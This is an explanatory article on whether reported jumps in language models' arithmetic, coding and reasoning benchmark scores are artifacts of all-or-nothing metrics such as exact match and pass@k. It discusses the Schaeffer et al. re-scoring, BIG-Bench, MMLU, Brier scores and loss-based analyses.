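# Pass@k and Reasoning Benchmark Thresholds: Which Reported Jumps in Code and Reasoning Ability Vanish Under Smooth Metrics

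## How pass/fail scoring can make gradual progress look sudden

Large language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict text, tend to get better as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Most of this improvement is gradual, but researchers have also reported abilities that small models seemed to lack altogether and that appeared once models passed a certain size. Many of these abilities are in arithmetic, programming and multi-step reasoning. Something new may form inside a model at that size, or the ability may have been growing all along, unnoticed because the score gave credit only for a fully correct answer.

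Whether the jumps are real matters for forecasting, because if abilities can arrive without warning, dangerous ones might too. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) acknowledges this worry, then argues that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. The dispute is still open. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents multi-step reasoning and specialized coding as examples of sudden abilities, then describes the objection. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all.

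### The definition of an emergent ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition of an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, scores stay near the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes, then climb well above it past some critical size.

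Schaeffer and colleagues split this definition into two properties. *Sharpness* means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. *Unpredictability* means that nobody foresaw the model size at which this would happen. Evidence against one is not evidence against the other, since forecasters may correctly predict a steep rise or fail to predict a gradual one.

Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an example of a surprising improvement. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than chance on it even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a differently built model of similar size. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such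 a redesign.

The jumps are puzzling because a more basic measure of performance, *cross-entropy loss*, shows none. Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 99% has a loss of 0.01.

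A *scaling curve* plots performance against model size, training compute or the loss reached in pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text. Loss curves are very regular, and Wei and colleagues cite some that span more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss falls steadily even while scores on certain tasks stay flat and then jump.

### Scores that give all or nothing

Most tasks with reported jumps use a *thresholded score*, which gives full credit or none. *Exact match* is 1 if the output equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Multiple-choice grade* is 1 if the model rates the correct option most likely and 0 otherwise. Code usually gets credit only if it passes every one of a set of automatic tests.

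A *smooth metric*, by contrast, changes a little when the model's output probabilities change a little. Cross-entropy loss on the correct answer is one. *Token edit distance*, the number of tokens that someone would have to change, add or remove to turn the output into the reference answer, serves the same purpose for written answers, though it approximates smoothness only as an average over many outputs. For multiple-choice questions there is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the model's probabilities for the options and the right answer:

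Brier score = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both edit distance and Brier score.

The threshold is easiest to see in multiple-choice questions. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a model's probability for the right answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question while its accuracy stays at zero, as long as a wrong answer remains more likely. Suppose that on a question with four options, a small model gives the right one 0.01 and a wrong one 0.97, and a larger model gives them 0.45 and 0.46, with the remainder split evenly in each case. The Brier score falls from 1.92 to 0.52, but the grade is 0 both times. If a still larger model moves two percentage points from the wrong option to the right one, the Brier score falls only to 0.48, but the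 grade rises from 0 to 1.

With exact match the trouble comes from multiplication. If an answer has L tokens and each is right with independent probability q, the whole answer is right with probability q^L. For an answer of 10 tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
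| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five expected errors but adds less than three points to the exact-match score. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one expected error and adds 55 points. The chance of an exact match is still a smooth function of the token probabilities, but it is very steep, and longer answers make it steeper. At 0.9 per token, a 100-token answer is entirely correct only about three times in 100,000.

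Schaeffer and colleagues built their explanation on this formula. They assumed that loss per token falls as a power of model size, converted the loss into a probability per token, and raised that probability to the power L. The resulting curves looked much like the published jumps, although nothing in the calculation changes abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only an approximation. In real output, one early error can make everything after it wrong, and some tokens are much harder than others. How much this matters depends on how errors cluster. If a model got either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, 70% accuracy on tokens would mean 70% accuracy on answers, and scoring whole answers would not distort gradual progress. Even without independence, the probability of producing a particular answer is exactly the product of the probabilities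 the model assigns to its tokens, each conditional on the preceding tokens of that answer.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) provides some direct evidence of compounding in code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public software, and tested it on artificial problems that chained together simple string operations, such as converting a string to lowercase and then deleting every third character. Each added operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of roughly two to three, as one would expect if each step succeeded a third to a half of the time and the whole program needed all of them.

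### Pass@k

Researchers rarely compare a program with a reference solution, because many different programs do the same job. They run it against tests instead. The *pass rate* p of a model on a problem is the probability that one sampled answer is fully correct, which for code means that it passes every test. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is fully correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. One answer fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent answers all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single problem

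pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is a smooth function of p, the probability that a single sampled program is correct, and for k = 1 it equals p. The hard threshold in a coding benchmark therefore comes from the rule that a program must pass every test. A program that fails one test in eight scores the same as an empty file. The *per-test pass rate*, the share of a problem's tests that a program passes, is less strict. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, which introduced a large collection of coding problems, reported both scores. Chen and colleagues kept only the strict score, remarking that the per-test rate had been used to reduce noise when strict scores were very low. The per-test rate can also give undeserved credit, since a program that always returns zero may pass a few tests by luck.

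Although pass@k is smooth, the choice of k can still change the point at which an ability seems to appear. For example, four models of increasing size might have pass rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% on every problem. Their pass@100 scores would be about 1%, 10%, 63% and nearly 100%. The ability seems to appear with the fourth model under pass@1, but under pass@100 the second model already shows signs of it and the third solves most problems.

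In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) shows that pass@k always lies between 63% and 100% of the smaller of kp and 1, where p is the probability that a single sample passes. Pass@k grows in proportion to p while p is well below 1/k and levels off once p is well above it. The choice of k therefore determines the range of pass rates in which progress shows. On the hardest APPS problems, for example, Chen and colleagues measured a pass rate for Codex of 0.02% with one sample per problem and 3.23% with a thousand.

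Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives a pass@100 of nearly 100% for the first two and 39% for the last, so the average is about 80%. Putting the mean pass rate, 0.36, into the formula instead would give almost exactly 100%.

In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator draws n samples for a problem, counts the c that pass, and has to estimate pass@k from those. Chen and colleagues used

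pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. Any given group of k samples fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, so on average the fraction equals (1 − p)^k, and the estimate is unbiased.

The naive estimate, which substitutes the observed rate c/n for p in the formula, is too low on average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) attributes this to the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bending downward as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With one success in 200 samples and k = 100, the unbiased estimate is 50% and the naive one is 39%. The unbiased formula requires at least k samples per problem. Chen and colleagues drew 200 and used values of k no higher than 100.

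### Resolution

A score of zero may mean that a model cannot do a task, or that it succeeds too rarely to show up in the evaluation. *Resolution* is the smallest success probability an evaluation can distinguish from zero. For a single pass through a benchmark, Schaeffer and colleagues put it at one divided by the number of test items. HumanEval, the benchmark that accompanied Codex, has 164 Python problems, so with one answer per problem the lowest score above zero is 0.6%. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% on every problem would score zero about 85% of the time.

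Repeated sampling helps but does not remove the limit. Suppose a model fails a problem 200 times out of 200. This would happen in 37% of such runs if its true pass rate were 0.5%, and in about 5% if it were 1.5%. Two hundred failures therefore make a pass rate much above 1.5% unlikely, but they do not show that it is zero. This uncertainty is much larger for large k, because pass@1,000 on this problem could be anywhere from 0, if the pass rate is zero, to nearly 1, if it is 1.5%. Ye concludes more generally that when k is much larger than the number of samples, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k. They likewise support only a lower bound on the share of problems a model could ever solve.

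With enough samples, researchers can plot the *log pass rate*, the logarithm of p, which shows growth from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 as clearly as growth from 1% to 100%. On a linear axis, the first increase is invisible. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the log pass rate is reliable only when there are enough samples to measure small values of p. At very low rates, a few lucky guesses can also look like ability.

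### Three tests for a reported jump

In the *metric test*, researchers score the ability with a smooth metric to see whether the jump goes away. This takes little extra computation, since they can often reuse the same outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues used the test to challenge the reported jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raises the main objection, which is that a smooth substitute gives little information about the score people care about and does not explain why that score rose suddenly.

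Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make small compounding gains look like emergence. On six tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not predict from the loss at what model size the scores would rise. They also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. This weakens the compounding argument, though the multiple-choice threshold can still produce a jump on those tasks.

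In the *resolution test*, researchers measure the same score more finely, with more problems or more samples, and check whether the jump goes away. This answers Hu and colleagues' objection because the definition of success stays the same. The score also credits any correct program, whereas the probability of one reference solution leaves out all the others. When the two tests give different results, the resolution test should usually count for more. However, it works badly on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options already scores 25%, and Hu and colleagues concede that noise from guessing can hide the small gains they were looking for.

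The *forecast test* is whether anyone could have predicted the rise from smaller models. In the protocol set out in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), researchers score a benchmark with both a thresholded and a continuous measure, fit a curve to the models below the threshold, predict the size at which the thresholded score will rise sharply, and compare that prediction with the result. A curve fitted after the larger models' results are known is much weaker evidence, since many curves can fit the same known points.

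A smooth metric can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On their main example benchmark, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and switching to the Brier score did not restore it. These scores also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option, which fluctuates as models grow.

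Loss on general text is also a poor guide to reasoning scores. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models by their loss on ordinary web text and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match) with their scores on six hard reasoning benchmarks.

These tests lead to one of three verdicts on the sharpness of a jump. It *vanishes* if a suitable smooth metric, or a finer measurement of the original score, shows gradual improvement across the range where the ability seemed to appear suddenly. It *survives* if the change is still abrupt under such measurement. Survival doesn't prove that the model has a new internal mechanism. Zhao would also check whether the jump depends on the prompt or on a mixture of easy and hard questions, and would look for internal changes that researchers can switch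 off and restore. A jump is *untested* if nobody has published a measurement fine enough to decide. Whether the jump was predictable is a separate question in each case, because a jump can vanish under a better metric and still have surprised everyone.

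## Multi-digit arithmetic in GPT-3

The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability is one of the earliest reported, and Schaeffer and colleagues built their main experiment around it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, tested arithmetic with ten sets of 2,000 random problems, phrased as plain questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The researchers put 50 solved examples in the prompt and gave credit only for exactly the right number.

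### The reported jump

GPT-3 was a family of eight models of different sizes. On addition they scored as follows:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
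| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The largest model also solved 94% of three-digit subtractions, about a quarter of the four-digit problems and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. It solved 29% of two-digit multiplications, compared with 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used the three-digit curve as a leading example of an ability appearing abruptly. The paper compared the curve to a hockey stick, with arithmetic appearing "after several orders of magnitude of nothing". Wei and colleagues listed three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, or about 2×10²² training operations, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion, or about 3×10²³. They reported a similar jump in LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models. On a benchmark combining three-digit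 addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, LaMDA scored near zero until it reached 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the threshold does not depend on arithmetic alone. Wei and colleagues made the same point and expected that better training data could lower the threshold. Much smaller models have since learned to add and subtract without fine-tuning on arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on simple addition and subtraction for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and at least 99% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion.

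OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for their three-digit test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, so memorization doesn't explain the model's scores. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1. A sum with a missed carry may have only one wrong digit, but exact match scores it as zero, just as it would a random number.

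### The 2023 re-scoring

When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered four models from the GPT-3 family (which by then included InstructGPT, a version trained further to follow instructions). These had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues gave them two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. From the compounding formula they derived three predictions:

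1. If the same outputs are scored with token edit distance, performance should improve steadily with model size.
2. Exact match should also improve steadily, once there are enough test problems to measure very low scores.
3. As answers get longer, exact match should fall roughly geometrically, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length.

To test the first prediction, Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the problems by the length of the correct answer. Under exact match, the models showed a jump on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, their plots showed steady improvement on both tasks instead of a jump. Edit distance also grew with answer length roughly as predicted.

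To test the second prediction, Schaeffer and colleagues kept exact match as the metric and generated more test problems. With this finer measurement, all four models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which confirmed the rest of the third prediction.

These results are separate. The second is harder to dispute because an answer still had to be entirely correct to count. This second result contradicts the claim that small models lacked the ability altogether.

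OpenAI's own scores already suggested this in 2020. Someone who answered 999 to every three-digit addition problem would get about 2 in 2,000 right. The 350-million-parameter model got 9 right, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18. Both scores are better than guessing, though they look like zero on a linear graph.

### Whether edit distance measures addition

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that edit distance rewards wrong sums. Their example is 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answers 2724 and 9734 each have one wrong digit, so they get the same edit distance, but the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 10.

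Other partial-credit scores are also biased. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) compares exact match with relative error and a score based on edit distance. Relative error easily separates 2724 (72% off) from 9734 (0.1% off), but it gives extra weight to the leading digits and the length of the answer, so a model could score well by estimating.

A model can also improve its edit distance without learning to add. Once it learns to give four-digit answers when four digits are needed, it will match about one digit in ten by chance. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate often gives the first. The middle digits are harder because they depend on carries. A model could therefore improve steadily on the first and last digits while still being unable to carry.

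Some evidence of such a mismatch also exists outside arithmetic. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. Exact match jumped, while edit distance improved at first and then went flat. The two scores correlated only weakly, and edit distance did not reliably separate easy words from hard ones.

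Partial credit is still reasonable for arithmetic, up to a point. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Sanmi Koyejo, the re-scoring's senior author, describes it as measuring how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. GPT-3's missed carries suggest that some of its near misses came from a partly working procedure. The edit-distance result is good evidence that the models' answers came steadily closer to the right string of digits, but weaker evidence that their ability to add grew at the same rate. The log probability of the correct answer would have been a better smooth metric because it gives no credit for wrong sums, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not report it for GPT-3.

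### The missing 13-billion-parameter model

Four model sizes are very few for a claim about smoothness. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as one of three reasons a curve can look sharper than it is, but their experiment has no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. This 26-fold gap includes the 13-billion model, where Wei and colleagues placed the three-digit jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also left out three-digit addition, the best-known case, and used two solved examples per prompt where OpenAI had used 50. The number of examples may matter, since the largest model scored 34% on three-digit addition with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with 50.

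OpenAI's original scores allow a rough estimate of accuracy per digit. If a three-digit answer is right only when three independent digits are right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the exact-match score. This gives 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. A roughly 50-fold increase in size adds 10 points, and the next doubling adds 23. About half of the sums have four digits, but taking the fourth root gives a similar curve. Compounding over digits therefore explains part of the jump in three-digit addition, but a sharp bend remains after correcting for it.

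The bend also appears on a logarithmic scale, where compounding should distort it less. The score on three-digit addition rose sixfold from the smallest model to the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then ninefold when size doubled to 13 billion. Extending a straight line through the smallest and 6.7-billion models on logarithmic axes would give about 1% for the 13-billion model and 4% for the largest, but they scored 8% and 80%.

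This check is limited because digits are not independent and a token need not be a single digit. *Modular Arithmetic* notes that some models have tokens for whole numbers such as 147. If a model writes its answer as one token, errors cannot compound across tokens, and the jump would need another explanation. OpenAI also published only one model per size, so part of the bend could be chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition from different random starting points fall into distinct groups even under a continuous score.

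Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about the plots in the re-scoring. They find the edit-distance curves irregular for some answer lengths, and they point out that the logarithmic axis used for the exact-match results with extra test problems makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look small. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues say their formula matches the results "qualitatively", without giving error bounds or a statistical test. I think the logarithmic axis is the right choice for showing that small models have some ability, but a poor one for showing that the last step was small.

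### When only the whole answer counts

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that many abrupt jumps disappear under another metric but denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage. He compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height nears one meter.

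Barak's reason is that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get every step right. The steep rise caused by compounding is then a property of the task as much as of the score. For example, a model that gets 80% of three-digit sums right would get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time.

Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might therefore not show which new tasks the model will solve. This applies less to addition, whose steps are familiar from school, than to writing a proof or a large program. It still limits how much forecasters can learn from the GPT-3 result, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose a task whose parts were easy to score.

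Jason Wei argues in Quanta Magazine that the original reports were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li says that the re-scoring does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede Wei's point. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study that tests whether people's judgments have thresholds.

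A model can also pass such a threshold by reasoning more, without being any larger. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) scored models on whether the first 15 significant digits of an answer were all correct. GPT-5 got 14% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 98% with maximal reasoning, a difference that a forecast based on size alone would have missed.

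Schaeffer and colleagues claim less in their paper than its title might suggest. They write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have such abilities. They also softened their wording between versions, from writing in the May 2023 preprint that the researcher's choice of metric creates emergent abilities to writing in the conference version that this choice can explain them. Schaeffer went further when speaking to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, which is a broader claim than the GPT-3 experiment supports.

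The jumps in four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication vanish under a smooth metric, but the evidence comes from only four model sizes, and the metric gives credit for wrong answers. The best-known jump, in three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, is untested because the re-scoring included neither that task nor that model. Small models also scored above zero on that task, but OpenAI's original scores bend more sharply than compounding alone would predict.

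## BIG-Bench and MMLU: reasoning tasks marked right or wrong

Outside arithmetic, most of the reported jumps in reasoning come from two benchmarks. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to proverbs. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Compounding errors do little to explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, so the dispute over those jumps is mostly about how a model divides its probability among the options.

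### Where the jumps appeared

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Their definition of an emergent ability leaves open how close to random guessing the small models must score, so two of the authors had to agree on every task they labeled emergent. Counting the tasks in their appendix gives:

| How scores change with model size | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 58 | Date understanding, object counting |
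| Jump with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Logical deduction, word unscrambling |
| Jump only with PaLM | 42 | Logic grid puzzles, causal judgment |
| No model beats guessing | 45 | Sudoku, multistep arithmetic |
| Other, such as too noisy to classify | 40 | Boolean expressions, spelling bee |

Accuracy at unscrambling words and transliterating the phonetic alphabet jumped at about the same model sizes as accuracy at arithmetic, 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat guessing, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, despite having more parameters and more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason, since PaLM was trained on more code and more multilingual text than LaMDA.

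On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, which scores 25%. The largest models in three families did much better, but none of the families had a model in between:

| Family | Last model near guessing | First model well above it | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14-fold |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
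| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |

An ability that grew steadily across such a gap would still look like a jump on these plots. The threshold also fell quickly. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, released in 2023, beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

The jumps do not cluster in tasks that need many steps. The BIG-Bench categories with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding, while arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares. On MMLU, the humanities and social sciences gained the most between the last two model sizes, and science and mathematics the least.

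Five tasks in the appendix are plainly about programming. Scores jump with PaLM on the three that involve following code or algorithms: "auto debugging", "code line description" and "cs algorithms". The other two, "program synthesis" and "python programming challenge", require writing code, and no model did better than chance on them. The three jumps are untested because researchers ran the two main checks on BIG-Bench, a loss check and a Brier-score check, on LaMDA, which scored near random on all three tasks.

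### Loss on six tasks

Wei and colleagues ran the loss check themselves on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's score jumps, plotting the usual score next to the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer. In three of the tasks the model writes an answer (arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and word unscrambling), and in the other three it chooses one. On all six, the loss improved among models of up to about 27 billion parameters while their scores stayed close to random, so the small models were changing in ways the usual scores did not show.

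On the three written tasks, the loss curve also bends at the model size where the score jumps, which Wei and colleagues call an "elbow". This counts against a pure metric explanation, because Schaeffer and colleagues assumed in their calculation that loss falls as a power of model size, and a power law has no such bend. On these tasks the thresholded score probably exaggerated a real change in the rate of improvement. Some of the bend may come from LaMDA's training, however, because the models differed in training data as well as size. The 69-billion-parameter model was trained on about twice as much text as the 29-billion model, and the 137-billion model on about five times as much.

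The multiple-choice tasks are harder to interpret, because the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. Both average losses can fall even though the probabilities of the options must sum to 1. Suppose a small model answers two-option questions by putting 99% on one option at random. Half the time the right option gets 0.99 and half the time 0.01, so its average loss is 2.31, and so is the average loss of the wrong option. A larger model that always puts 50% on each option has a loss of 0.69 on both. The loss has fallen by 70%, but both models score 50%, no better than guessing.

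Wei and colleagues give the same explanation for LaMDA, that larger models produce less extreme probabilities. At a certain model size, the log probabilities of right and wrong options separate and accuracy rises substantially. The early fall in loss on multiple-choice tasks is therefore poor evidence that reasoning was improving before accuracy rose. The data are also thin for one of the three tasks, on logical arguments, which has only 32 questions.

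Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit. They scored three emergent tasks with written answers using every metric BIG-Bench provides for them, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate similarity. Performance on all three tasks jumped under every metric. This shows that exact match alone didn't cause those jumps, but partial credit doesn't by itself make a metric smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues list one version of ROUGE among the metrics that can produce a jump.

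### Which metrics show jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues approached BIG-Bench from the other direction. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should show up under every reasonable metric, whereas an artifact should show up only under some. To search the published results they used a formula from the BIG-Bench project:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighboring sizes)

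The sign is positive if the best model is larger than the worst. Results of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 across five model sizes give a score of 60/15, or 4. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 give 60/1, or 60. The formula uses the order of the model sizes but ignores the gaps between them, so a wide gap can raise the score even if the ability grows steadily with size.

At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Because a high emergence score only suggests a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues then checked labels that Jason Wei had assigned by hand. In those labels, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

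These numbers fit the metric explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Several of the 39 metrics are specialized, such as scores for gender bias, and could apply to only a few tasks. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the other metrics mostly show no jump. This is stronger evidence, although the three tasks that jumped under every metric for Wei and colleagues are exceptions.

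Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably show a jump by chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for tasks like arithmetic, where the scores of both GPT-3 and LaMDA jumped.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

The meta-analysis was limited to published scores, but BIG-Bench had also released LaMDA's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took tasks on which LaMDA's score jumps under multiple-choice grade and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared from the plots because of the change in metric alone.

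Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a model's Brier score can improve without its answers getting better. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that is always certain of A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has 0.75. The second model has the better (lower) score, although neither model's answers depend on the question. Du and colleagues argue that only scores below 0.75 should count as ability on such a test.

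They then apply this to the four LaMDA tasks in the plots, which have 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. They infer from the size of the plotted values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. On that assumption, guessing scores 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model beats those scores. Most of the smooth improvement would then come from smaller models assigning less probability to their wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had found the same drift toward moderate probabilities in their loss check.

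If Du and colleagues are right about the scaling of the plots, the Brier test removes the jump from the graph but doesn't show that the ability grew gradually. Only one model is above the guessing level, so the test can't show whether the rise was slow or sudden. I would therefore treat these four jumps as untested, although they are often cited as having vanished.

### MMLU plotted against loss

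Du and colleagues also ran their own experiment, plotting performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They trained 28 smaller models as well, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All the models shared the same data mixture, tokenizer and basic architecture.

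On eight of the twelve test sets, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval and two sets of school maths problems, performance stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The three model sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss. The 28 smaller models, which were trained for less time, stayed close to random on those four test sets.

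For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. Both measures started to improve on guessing at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been falling before that point, but only toward 0.75, the score for guessing evenly among four choices. They did not repeat the analysis on the maths problems, where the model has to write out its answer, so we can't draw conclusions from it about generative tasks.

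The eight test sets that improve steadily strengthen their case. One of them, a reading comprehension test called RACE, has nearly the same format as MMLU, with multiple-choice exam questions and solved examples in the prompt. RACE answers are also marked right or wrong, yet accuracy improves from the outset, so this kind of scoring alone is not enough to produce a flat stretch. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to difficulty, since the answer to a RACE question is in the passage, whereas MMLU requires outside knowledge.

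The same metric led to opposite conclusions partly because the two groups read it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues counted any fall in the Brier score as progress, and Du and colleagues counted only progress beyond guessing. The data differed too:

- **Tasks and models.** One test used BIG-Bench tasks and LaMDA, the other used exams and purpose-built bilingual models.
- **Density.** LaMDA has only three sizes above 10 billion parameters, too few to locate a bend. Du and colleagues had dozens of checkpoints per model.
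- **Horizontal axis.** Model size leaves out how long a model trained. Pre-training loss reflects both.

Du and colleagues connect the two axes with a standard formula. For a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. If an ability appears once loss falls below a threshold η, it appears at the size

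N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More or better data lowers the loss at a given model size and so lowers this critical size. That would explain why later, smaller models could pass MMLU thresholds that once seemed to need 70 billion parameters or more. The change of axis cannot create the bend, because the formula relating loss to size is smooth.

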